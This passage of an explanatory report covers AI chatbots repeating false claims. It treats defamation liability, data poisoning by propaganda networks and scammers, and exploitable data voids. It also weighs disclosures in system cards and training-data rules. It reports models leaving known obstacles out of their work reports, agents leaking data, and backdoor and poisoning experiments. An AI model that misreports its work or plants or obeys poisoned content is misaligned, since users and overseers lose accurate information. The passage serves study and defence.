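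A warning could also hurt a company in cases about private individuals, who don't usually have to prove actual malice. Adams quotes a Tennessee rule under which negligence in failing to find out the truth can be enough. The company could cite its warning as evidence that it took some care, but the plaintiff could reply that the company foresaw false accusations and did nothing to prevent them except tell readers to be careful. The outcome would probably depend on what else the company could have done at a reasonable cost.

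In the Munich case, it didn't matter whether Google had been careful, because the publishers only wanted the statements to stop, and German law doesn't require fault for that. A warning could matter only by changing how readers understood the answer. The court mentioned that the overviews contained no warning, so a prominent one might have weakened that part of its reasoning. But the court would still have found that the claims were Google's own, and it probably would have reached the same result. European privacy regulators have likewise found that OpenAI's warnings don't satisfy the duty to keep personal data accurate.

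Neither the Munich court nor the Delaware court had evidence on whether warnings change what readers do. There is reason to doubt that a general warning would protect someone's reputation, because even an accurate one can leave readers quite confident in a false answer. If a notice above the Munich overview had given the exact error rate, 9%, a reader who took it fully into account would still have thought the shop was very probably a scam, and would have bought the book somewhere else.

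General warnings work better when the reader is the one at risk and can easily check the answer. A user who asks for the dose of a medicine has a good reason to look at the package, and a warning may remind them to do so. Someone who reads an accusation about a stranger has little reason to spend ten minutes verifying it, because the stranger is the one harmed if it is wrong.

Readers learn more from a specific warning. When ChatGPT told Novak that it couldn't verify whether his phone number was current, he knew which fact to doubt. Google could similarly check whether an accusation against a named person or company appears in a linked page about that person or company, and leave it out of the overview if it doesn't. This check would have caught the false connection in Munich, and probably the error in the doctor's case too if the pages clearly identified the other professor.

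Such a check would have drawbacks. Some scams operate under several names, and an overview that connects them can save people money even if no single page lists them all. At the hearing, Google suggested that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it gave the court no evidence for this. More likely, Google would show fewer overviews for searches that combine a name with a word like "scam", and users would see the ordinary links instead.

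## False content planted or produced on purpose

In the Munich case, the web pages may all have been accurate, and Google's model most likely mixed them up. Other answers are wrong because someone put false content online to deceive people. Planting such content so that a model will learn or retrieve it and repeat it is called data poisoning. The most widely discussed example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages.

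NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the sites. They publish no original articles and copy from Russian state media, officials and influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of the English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month.

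NewsGuard concludes that the network writes for AI models instead of people. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This is suggestive, but the network's low traffic could also mean that it is bad at attracting readers. The evidence of intent is more direct for another operation. The newsletter International Intrigue describes leaked documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which a Kremlin-linked unit details 200,000 German web pages meant to manipulate the sources AI systems use.

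### Two routes into an answer

A planted page can affect a model's answers if a developer includes it in the training data. This route is slow, because a page published today can affect only models trained later. Repeating the false content across many pages helps the planter, and translated or reworded copies can get past deduplication. Blocking the original sites may not be enough either, because other sites can cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data.

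The other route is retrieval, which only requires that the page turn up when a chatbot searches the web. BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Nobody trains and releases a new model that fast, so the systems must have retrieved his page.

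Germain also had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the topic was flat. Researchers call a topic with few good sources a data void. A chatbot that reads ten pages about an event will probably see mostly reliable ones if there are 500 reliable articles and five planted ones, but it will see only false ones if the five planted articles are all that exist.

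Invented events create data voids almost automatically, because newspapers don't usually report that something didn't happen. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Mainstream outlets hadn't covered the claim. When GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, whether Russia had taken the town, one of its answers was a plain yes.

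### Why one study found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network to ten chatbots, wording each claim in three ways. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School (HKS) Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

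The prompts explain part of the difference. One of NewsGuard's three prompt styles was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated a user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. For example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had, though he had not. The HKS study asked whether Zelensky had banned the network, and no answer cited a Pravda site, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

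NewsGuard's report doesn't break down its result by prompt style. If the malicious prompts succeeded 60% of the time and the other two styles 20%, the average would still be 33%, but an ordinary user would face a much lower risk. A 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, provides some evidence of such a gap. Odessa Journal reports that chatbots in the study cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources in about 25% of answers to malicious prompts and just over 10% of answers to neutral ones.

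The two teams also counted misinformation differently. NewsGuard counted an answer if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's rule is stricter but not unreasonable, because readers may never reach the caveat. In a later test, Meta AI wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

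NewsGuard's sample included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi, which the HKS study left out. This difference could matter a lot, since Pi repeated false claims 57% of the time and Claude 10% in a later NewsGuard audit, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha. The HKS study's 416 answers also came from only 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times, so one unusually easy or difficult prompt could change the overall rate by several percentage points.

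Timing may also have contributed. NewsGuard published its report on March 6, 2025, and the HKS team ran its test on April 22, using five prompts adapted from that report. By then, a chatbot searching for one of those claims could have found NewsGuard's debunking, so the report may have helped fill the data voids it had exposed.

The results are closer on citations. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers (12%) linked to false stories on Pravda sites. In the HKS study, 34 answers (8%) cited the network, though only four used it to support a false claim. Nearly all 34 were among the 104 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, so the risk depended heavily on the product.

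Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, not manipulation, explain these citations. All 34 came in response to narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard and 20 that the team wrote about claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. They reason that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites should also have appeared for broader topics.

This is good evidence against the idea that the network has changed models' answers about Ukraine in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because planted pages should work best where nothing competes with them. A data void explains why a chatbot picks a false page but not why someone wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that Pravda does, since it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject. Ridl, which publishes analysis of Russia, also considers the two studies compatible.

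### Measurements from 2026

The largest test so far supports the lower estimates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives aligned with those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions.

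For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods in July. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the falsehood was true. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines, which people often use instead of a chatbot. AI summaries in search results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims.

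Other studies deliberately looked for weak spots. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a test by the British think tank Demos, which used 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. One claim was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a co-author's summary of the study, puts the total number of answers at 3,000. At least one of the models tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was already out of date, and OpenAI said it had been available only to developers.

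GDI tested only data voids. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, counted citations rather than false claims. AllSides reports the memo's main result in *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Test | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
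| Demos (Nilsson-Julien) | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Endorsing the material or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | Recent falsehoods from three countries | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| FDD | International conflicts | Citing state-aligned media | 57% (AllSides) |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with its source | About 70% |

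Many of the 70% of answers that repeated the claim also named the source or warned the reader. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers, which is still a lot. Together, the studies suggest that chatbots handle well-known propaganda fairly well and obscure claims badly. Only the companies can tell how often real users ask about obscure claims.

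Results can also get worse over time. NewsGuard found in May 2025 that Claude gave false information on 3 of 45 prompts (about 7%) about Russian claims. Decode39, an Italian news site, reports that in late April 2026 Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media in all of those cases. The two sets of prompts may not be comparable. The citations again suggest that the false claims came from pages Claude retrieved.

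GDI tested blocking the sites as a remedy by having Claude exclude 191 of them from its searches. The sites then appeared in one answer, down from 30 of 34. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, although the test was too small to detect a modest difference. The claims had probably spread to sites that weren't on the list.

### What researchers have planted through training

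Controlled experiments show that a little planted text can change a model's weights in harmful ways. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data.

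The planted behavior was a backdoor, a hidden response that made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary web pages don't contain that phrase, so the 250 documents had no other text to compete with. A lie about Zelensky is very different because it competes with everything else about him in the training data. The World Economic Forum cites the figure of 250 in a discussion of planted disinformation, where a reader could easily mistake it for the number of pages needed to make a chatbot state a lie as fact, which the experiment did not measure.

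The other experiment, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), did plant false claims. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, but they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Checking the models' answers against a database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

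For VaultGemma, which was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 130 million tokens, or 260,000 articles of 500 tokens each. The Pravda network publishes more than that in a month, so volume is probably not the main obstacle. But the network's articles cover many subjects and would have to get through a developer's filters, while the researchers put their text straight into the dataset. The medical models were also small research models without a chatbot's post-training or web search. Neither experiment shows that anyone has planted a false belief in a deployed chatbot.

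The best evidence about training and commercial models concerns propaganda that governments wrote for people to read. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a public training dataset shared long passages with state-coordinated news. Only 12% of these documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking such sites would miss most of them. Commercial models completed 3% to almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from this news when given the first half, which suggests that the models had memorized those phrases. Co-author Solomon Messing reports on his website, solomonmg, that newer models complete such phrases at substantially higher rates.

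To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 examples, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model adopted a particular falsehood, and extra training at the end may have a stronger effect than mixing the same text into a huge dataset. Waight and colleagues think that the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it.

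### Fake customer-service numbers

Scammers plant false content to make money. Freiberger reports in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* that the security company Aurascape found scammers had posted fake support numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, presenting them as companies' official lines. Google's AI Overviews then displayed such numbers to people looking for customer service. Some users said they had nearly fallen for fake numbers for the Indian delivery company Swiggy and the cruise operator Royal Caribbean.

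Freiberger writes that the scammers' phone numbers get into the models' training data. In most cases, the models more likely retrieve them from the web, because AI Overviews summarize search results and a scammer would not want to wait months for a new model. Companies that offer no telephone support are probably the most exposed, since any number a chatbot finds for them is wrong.

The people who planted these numbers meant to harm the customers who call them. Google wanted to provide the real number, but its software could not distinguish the planted text from an honest listing.

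Planted content is harder to prevent than a model's own mistakes, such as invented phone numbers, because scammers look for ways around new safeguards. A safeguard that does well in testing may therefore not stay effective for long. Showing the source doesn't solve the problem, because the source contains the fake number. Checking the number against the company's own website would help here too.

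### People who ask for disinformation

Other people have a model write the false content for them. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), OpenAI has blocked accounts that were linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar and used ChatGPT to create material for influence campaigns. Anthropic described a more automated operation in an April 2025 threat report. A commercial group had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Claude decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts, but none of the content went viral.

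Such reports cover only the accounts a company has caught. They can't show how much disinformation people produce with AI, and they miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computer, where no company can see the prompts or block the user. Alyukov and colleagues note that earlier reports from OpenAI and Google mostly described malicious users doing routine work, such as translating text and writing phishing messages.

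A developer has more options when the user means harm than when someone else has planted false content, because the model can refuse the request and the company can ban the account. But a request to translate an article or shorten a post may look innocent even if the text is propaganda, and a model can't always tell whether the facts a user supplies are true. Banning the account also leaves its published articles online. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used AI to publish more articles, and other companies' chatbots can retrieve them when someone asks about the war.

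## What model and system cards report

Developers know far more than outsiders about how often their models leak personal details or make things up. They publish some of what they know in system cards, model cards and technical reports, but each company chooses its own tests and changes them over time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out two days apart in September. Both companies released newer versions of these models in November. Google publishes model cards for Gemini and technical reports on Gemma, its family of open models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google measures memorization. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, includes a test on questions about people.

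| Disclosure | Document | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | A chart of errors on conversations that users had flagged |
| Hallucination rate | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | More right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5, with fewer abstentions |
| Test on questions about people | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Hallucinations on 33% of questions for o3 and 48% for o4-mini |
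| Memorization rate | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | A chart, with about 24 times as much near-copying as exact copying |
| Personal-data test | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | No personal information detected in memorized text |
| Personal-data test | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Data sent where it shouldn't go in 4.3% of simulated workplace tests |
| Sources of training data | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information |

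### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details and has the new model answer. It then checks whether the answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations likely to cause hallucinations.

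This way of choosing conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, and both fail in 40 of them. If the test consists of the 100 conversations in which the old model failed, the new model fails in only 40. It looks more than twice as good, although the two are equally reliable, because the test leaves out the 60 conversations in which only the new model fails. The effect would be smaller in OpenAI's comparison if few of the flags came from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier models they came from.

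Users also report only the errors they notice. Holmen knew that he hadn't murdered his sons, but a stranger reading the same answer would have had no reason to flag it. Removing identifying details probably also excludes many questions about private individuals, since "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" can't test anything without the name. The test is therefore better at detecting errors about history or medicine than false stories about ordinary people.

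Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list only this test under "Hallucinations".

OpenAI runs a related test in which the model needs to search the web but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but users can't tell from a ratio how often to expect the problem. The failure rates could be 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%.

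The November update did worse on a similar kind of honesty. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), including that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such an omission can mislead a user even if every sentence in the answer is true.

### PersonQA

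OpenAI's earlier test, PersonQA, came closer to Holmen's case. It asked a model questions about people and compared the answers with publicly available facts. The April 2025 card gave these results, which also cover o1, an earlier reasoning model:

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

If both rates are shares of all the questions, the last column is the remainder, presumably mostly abstentions. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall than o1, so it made more accurate claims and more false ones.

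That explanation is incomplete. Of the questions each model tried to answer, o1 got about 25% wrong (16 out of 63) and o3 about 36% (33 out of 92), so o3 answered more often but was less reliable when it did. A user who wanted as many correct facts as possible might still have preferred o3, but the people the questions were about had more reason to prefer o1.

The rates don't distinguish a wrong birth year from an invented conviction. The test also requires public facts to check the answers against, so it is unsuitable for someone like Fernando, about whom little is published. It can't detect a privacy leak, because it always counts a correct answer as a success. If a question asked for somebody's home address, a model that gave the correct address would score better than one that refused.

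The reported score for a single model can differ between cards. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 49% and 53%. The same card listed o4-mini at 36%, down from 48% in the April card. OpenAI may have used different settings, a different version of the model or a different grading method. A reader who compared the April figure for o4-mini with the August figure for gpt-oss-120b would have concluded that the two models were about equally reliable, although the August card showed a gap of 13 percentage points.

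The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card uses flagged conversations instead of PersonQA. These have the advantage of coming from real use and covering many more subjects, but without PersonQA, readers can't use the card to compare GPT-6 Astra with o3 on questions about people.

### Several hallucination rates from the same answers

Companies also calculate their rates differently. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

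| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions it didn't get right | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 points | −51 points |

Depending on the method used, a company could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 26%, 54% or 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI used the method that gives 26%. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark uses the one that would give 33% here.

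Anthropic has used the method in the last row. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with web search turned off. The score sensibly penalizes guessing, but it can hide a change that matters to users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. If the shares of right and wrong answers had each risen by five percentage points, the score would have stayed the same, but users would have seen five more wrong answers per 100 questions.

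Google has emphasized accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This figure doesn't show how often the model abstained on the other 27.9% of questions and how often it made up an answer. It probably made up an answer to most of them, since Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained on the original SimpleQA in a later experiment by Kalai and colleagues unless they added a safeguard.

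The companies' numbers would not be comparable even with a common formula. OpenAI now tests on conversations where earlier models failed, while SimpleQA consists of trivia-like questions with short answers. A model with web search will do better than the same model without it, and more reasoning can change how often a model abstains. When Kalai and colleagues ran what appears to be the same small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, it abstained on 63.2% of the questions, compared with 52% in OpenAI's card.

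### How Google measures memorization in Gemma

The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind ran the standard extraction test on samples from all of Gemma 3's training data collections. The memorization rate is the share of continuations that matched the original text exactly or approximately. An approximate match could differ from the original by up to 10%, or about five tokens, as in the later VaultGemma tests.

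Gemma 3 memorized much less of its training data than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions had similar memorization rates, and the 1-billion-parameter version had a lower one. The Gemma 3 technical report plots these rates on a logarithmic scale, so exact values are hard to read.

The approximate rate was about 24 times the exact rate on average, so a company that published only exact matches would seem to have a much smaller problem. Neither measure is ideal for private facts. A continuation that reproduces a paragraph but gets two digits of a phone number wrong counts as an approximate match, although it doesn't reveal the real number. A continuation that gives the right number in a completely different sentence counts as neither kind of match.

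The choice of passages matters even more. Most passages on the web are rare, and models seldom memorize rare passages, so an even sample produces a low average. Suppose Google tested a million passages, of which 999,000 were rare and 1,000 were heavily repeated. If the model memorized 0.01% of the rare ones and 25% of the repeated ones, the overall rate would be

$$0.999 \times 0.01\% + 0.001 \times 25\% \approx 0.035\%$$

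A reader who saw a rate of 0.035% might not suspect that the model reproduced a quarter of the repeated passages. In the real GPT-J results, the rate was also far lower in the random sample than in the sample weighted toward repeated text.

Memorization rates are a poor basis for ranking Gemma against another company's model, because each developer would be sampling its own training data. A company whose data contained more unusual web pages could get a lower rate without protecting anyone better. The rates are more useful for comparing models that Google tested in the same way, though the training data changed between generations.

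The team also ran the memorized outputs through Sensitive Data Protection, a Google service that detects personal information, and found none for any Gemma 3 model. This is fairly reassuring because the service is designed to flag too much rather than too little. But it checked only text that the first test had classified as memorized. If there were 350 such passages, as in the example above, and 0.85% of them contained personal information, the chance of finding none would still be $(1-0.0085)^{350}$, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a low rate, which is how the team interpreted it.

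Google has since released Gemma 4. Kili Technology, which sells data-labeling services, describes how Google removed examples containing certain personal information from the model's post-training data. Google also found that including examples of hedging and refusal improved the model's factuality. These details help explain the training process, but readers can't tell how much personal data got past a filter just from knowing that Google used one.

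### Personal data that an agent handles

Models increasingly work as agents that can read email, fill in forms and send messages. An agent can leak a customer list it has just opened, even if its weights contain no personal data about the customers.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would leak data while doing tasks in simulated workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-6 Astra sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

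OpenAI's products also give the model a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. With this policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell substantially, to 8.8%, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. The policy did reduce GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized transactions. The remaining leaks may be cases in which the model failed to identify its action as a disclosure and so did not ask for approval.

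This is one of the few privacy results in the card with exact numbers, and it concerns a realistic danger. It doesn't measure whether the model would reveal a phone number from its training data or tell a stalker where someone lives. Because the tests were deliberately built around ambiguous instructions, they also don't show how often a leak happens in an ordinary office.

### What the cards disclose about training data

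In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed three kinds of training data for GPT-5.2: public information on the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Nine months later, the data section for GPT-6 Astra mentioned only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information.

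The shorter version does not mention consumer conversations, the source that matters most to many readers. OpenAI was still using them for training by default in September 2026.

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information about the training data than earlier cards had contained. But its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that card for both the data and how Google processed it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026), which predates Gemini 4, likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for details of the architecture. Referring to an older card is reasonable if nothing has changed, but if a company has added new data since then, the older card describes a different dataset from the one used to train the new model.

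Mowshowitz, who reviews each new card, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's training section has no meaningful differences from previous ones.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers of foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many purposes) on what they disclose. The 2025 edition checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the topics on which companies were most secretive.

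Company scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged about 35.

The researchers changed both the criteria and the set of companies between 2024 and 2025, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not cleanly measure growing secrecy. They added indicators on subjects such as how developers acquire data and use information from their own products, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company that disclosed as much in 2025 as in 2024 could therefore have lost points, and a new company with a low score would have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive.

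The index can be demanding. One new question asks for the five largest sources of data from the developer's own products that were used to train the model. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google answered with a general description of its pre-training dataset and received no point. It is fair to ask this of a company that runs a search engine, an email service and a chatbot. Readers can't tell from a phrase like "diverse datasets" whether their own conversations played a large part in training.

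Another change makes the index less useful for studying accidental harm. Earlier editions had separate indicators for intentional harm, such as helping someone write malware, and unintentional harm, such as giving a pharmacy customer a stranger's phone number. The 2025 edition merged them, which makes some sense because one test can cover both and many cases don't fit neatly into either category. But AI companies now devote much of their system cards to misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and readers can't tell from a combined indicator whether the companies have tested for leaks and falsehoods as carefully.

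The index also measures disclosure, not safety. A company that publishes a terrible result could get a point that a company with excellent privacy protection but secret tests would not. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

### Copied risk sections

Thousands of smaller developers also publish model cards, mostly on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, a 2025 study, examined nearly 460,000 of these cards and found that 64,116, about 14%, had a section on risks. After consolidation, 2,863 distinct risks remained, drawn from just 2,672 cards.

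That is about 4% of the cards with a risk section. Some developers may have described the same risk independently, but copying probably explains most of the overlap. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from someone else's model, and a developer who adapts a model can easily reuse its card.

Some copying between model cards is justified. An adapted model starts with the original's weights, so it may contain the same memorized phone numbers and make the same mistakes. If the original card warned about these, the new card should repeat the warning.

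Adapting a model can add new risks. If a clinic fine-tunes an open model on patients' letters, the model may memorize parts of them. The original developer could not have known about those letters, so a section copied from its model card would warn about biased text from the internet but omit the medical records. Fine-tuning can also make an old warning obsolete, for example by teaching the model to abstain more often.

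Copying also makes it risky to judge how common a problem is by counting the cards that mention it. A hallucination warning that appears in 10,000 cards might come from one developer, whose paragraph the others pasted in without testing their own models.

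## Training-data summaries required by the EU and California

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention consumer conversations as a source of training data, but a second document about the model does because the EU requires developers to answer a question about them. California also has a law on training data, and the two laws make it harder for companies to omit this information.

### The EU template

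Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. This includes free, open models and every stage of training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers fill in. These are its main fields:

| Field | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
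|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three broad ranges for each type of data, such as text or images | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the others | Names of datasets that make up 3% or less of the public data of that type |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licensing deals, and for which types of data | The partners' names and what the data contains |
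| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the others | Names that are not public |
| Crawled websites | The names and behavior of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used people's interactions with the model or its other products, and which products | How many people or conversations |
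| Synthetic data (generated by AI) | Which models generated it | The generated text itself |

Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A final part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

The Commission left these gaps deliberately to protect trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data on the grounds that the copyright holders already know about the contracts they signed. That reasoning works for copyright but not for privacy, because when a forum licenses its archive to an AI company, the people who wrote the posts or are mentioned in them may never hear of it.

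The thresholds also let developers leave out a lot of detail. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets would not have to name any dataset with fewer than 300 billion. A collection like the Enron emails, from which many addresses leaked in experiments, would be far too small to name if the developer used it as a separate dataset. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so VaultGemma's 13 trillion would fall in the same range as 100 trillion.

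The template has no question about whether the training data contains personal data. It mentions personal data only as an example of what a developer might include in a general description. For details, the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers people to the companies' privacy statements.

### Dates and enforcement

Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the day they put a new model on the EU market. For older models, they have until August 2, 2027. These include the four commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested with books, and some of those models may be out of use by then. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might extend this grace period by presenting new models as updates of old ones.

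The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. A package of amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can also restrict access to a model. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes a public complaint tool that anyone can use to report a suspected violation.

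The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv that the Commission was asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December, but these would concern AI agents that hacked other companies. Poor summaries therefore don't seem to be the most urgent concern, and there is no public sign of a fine for a poor summary.

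### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. It has no grace period for older products and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a summary on its website before it releases a system or substantially changes one. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the 12 required topics:

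- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points there are, at least as a range
- what types of data points they are
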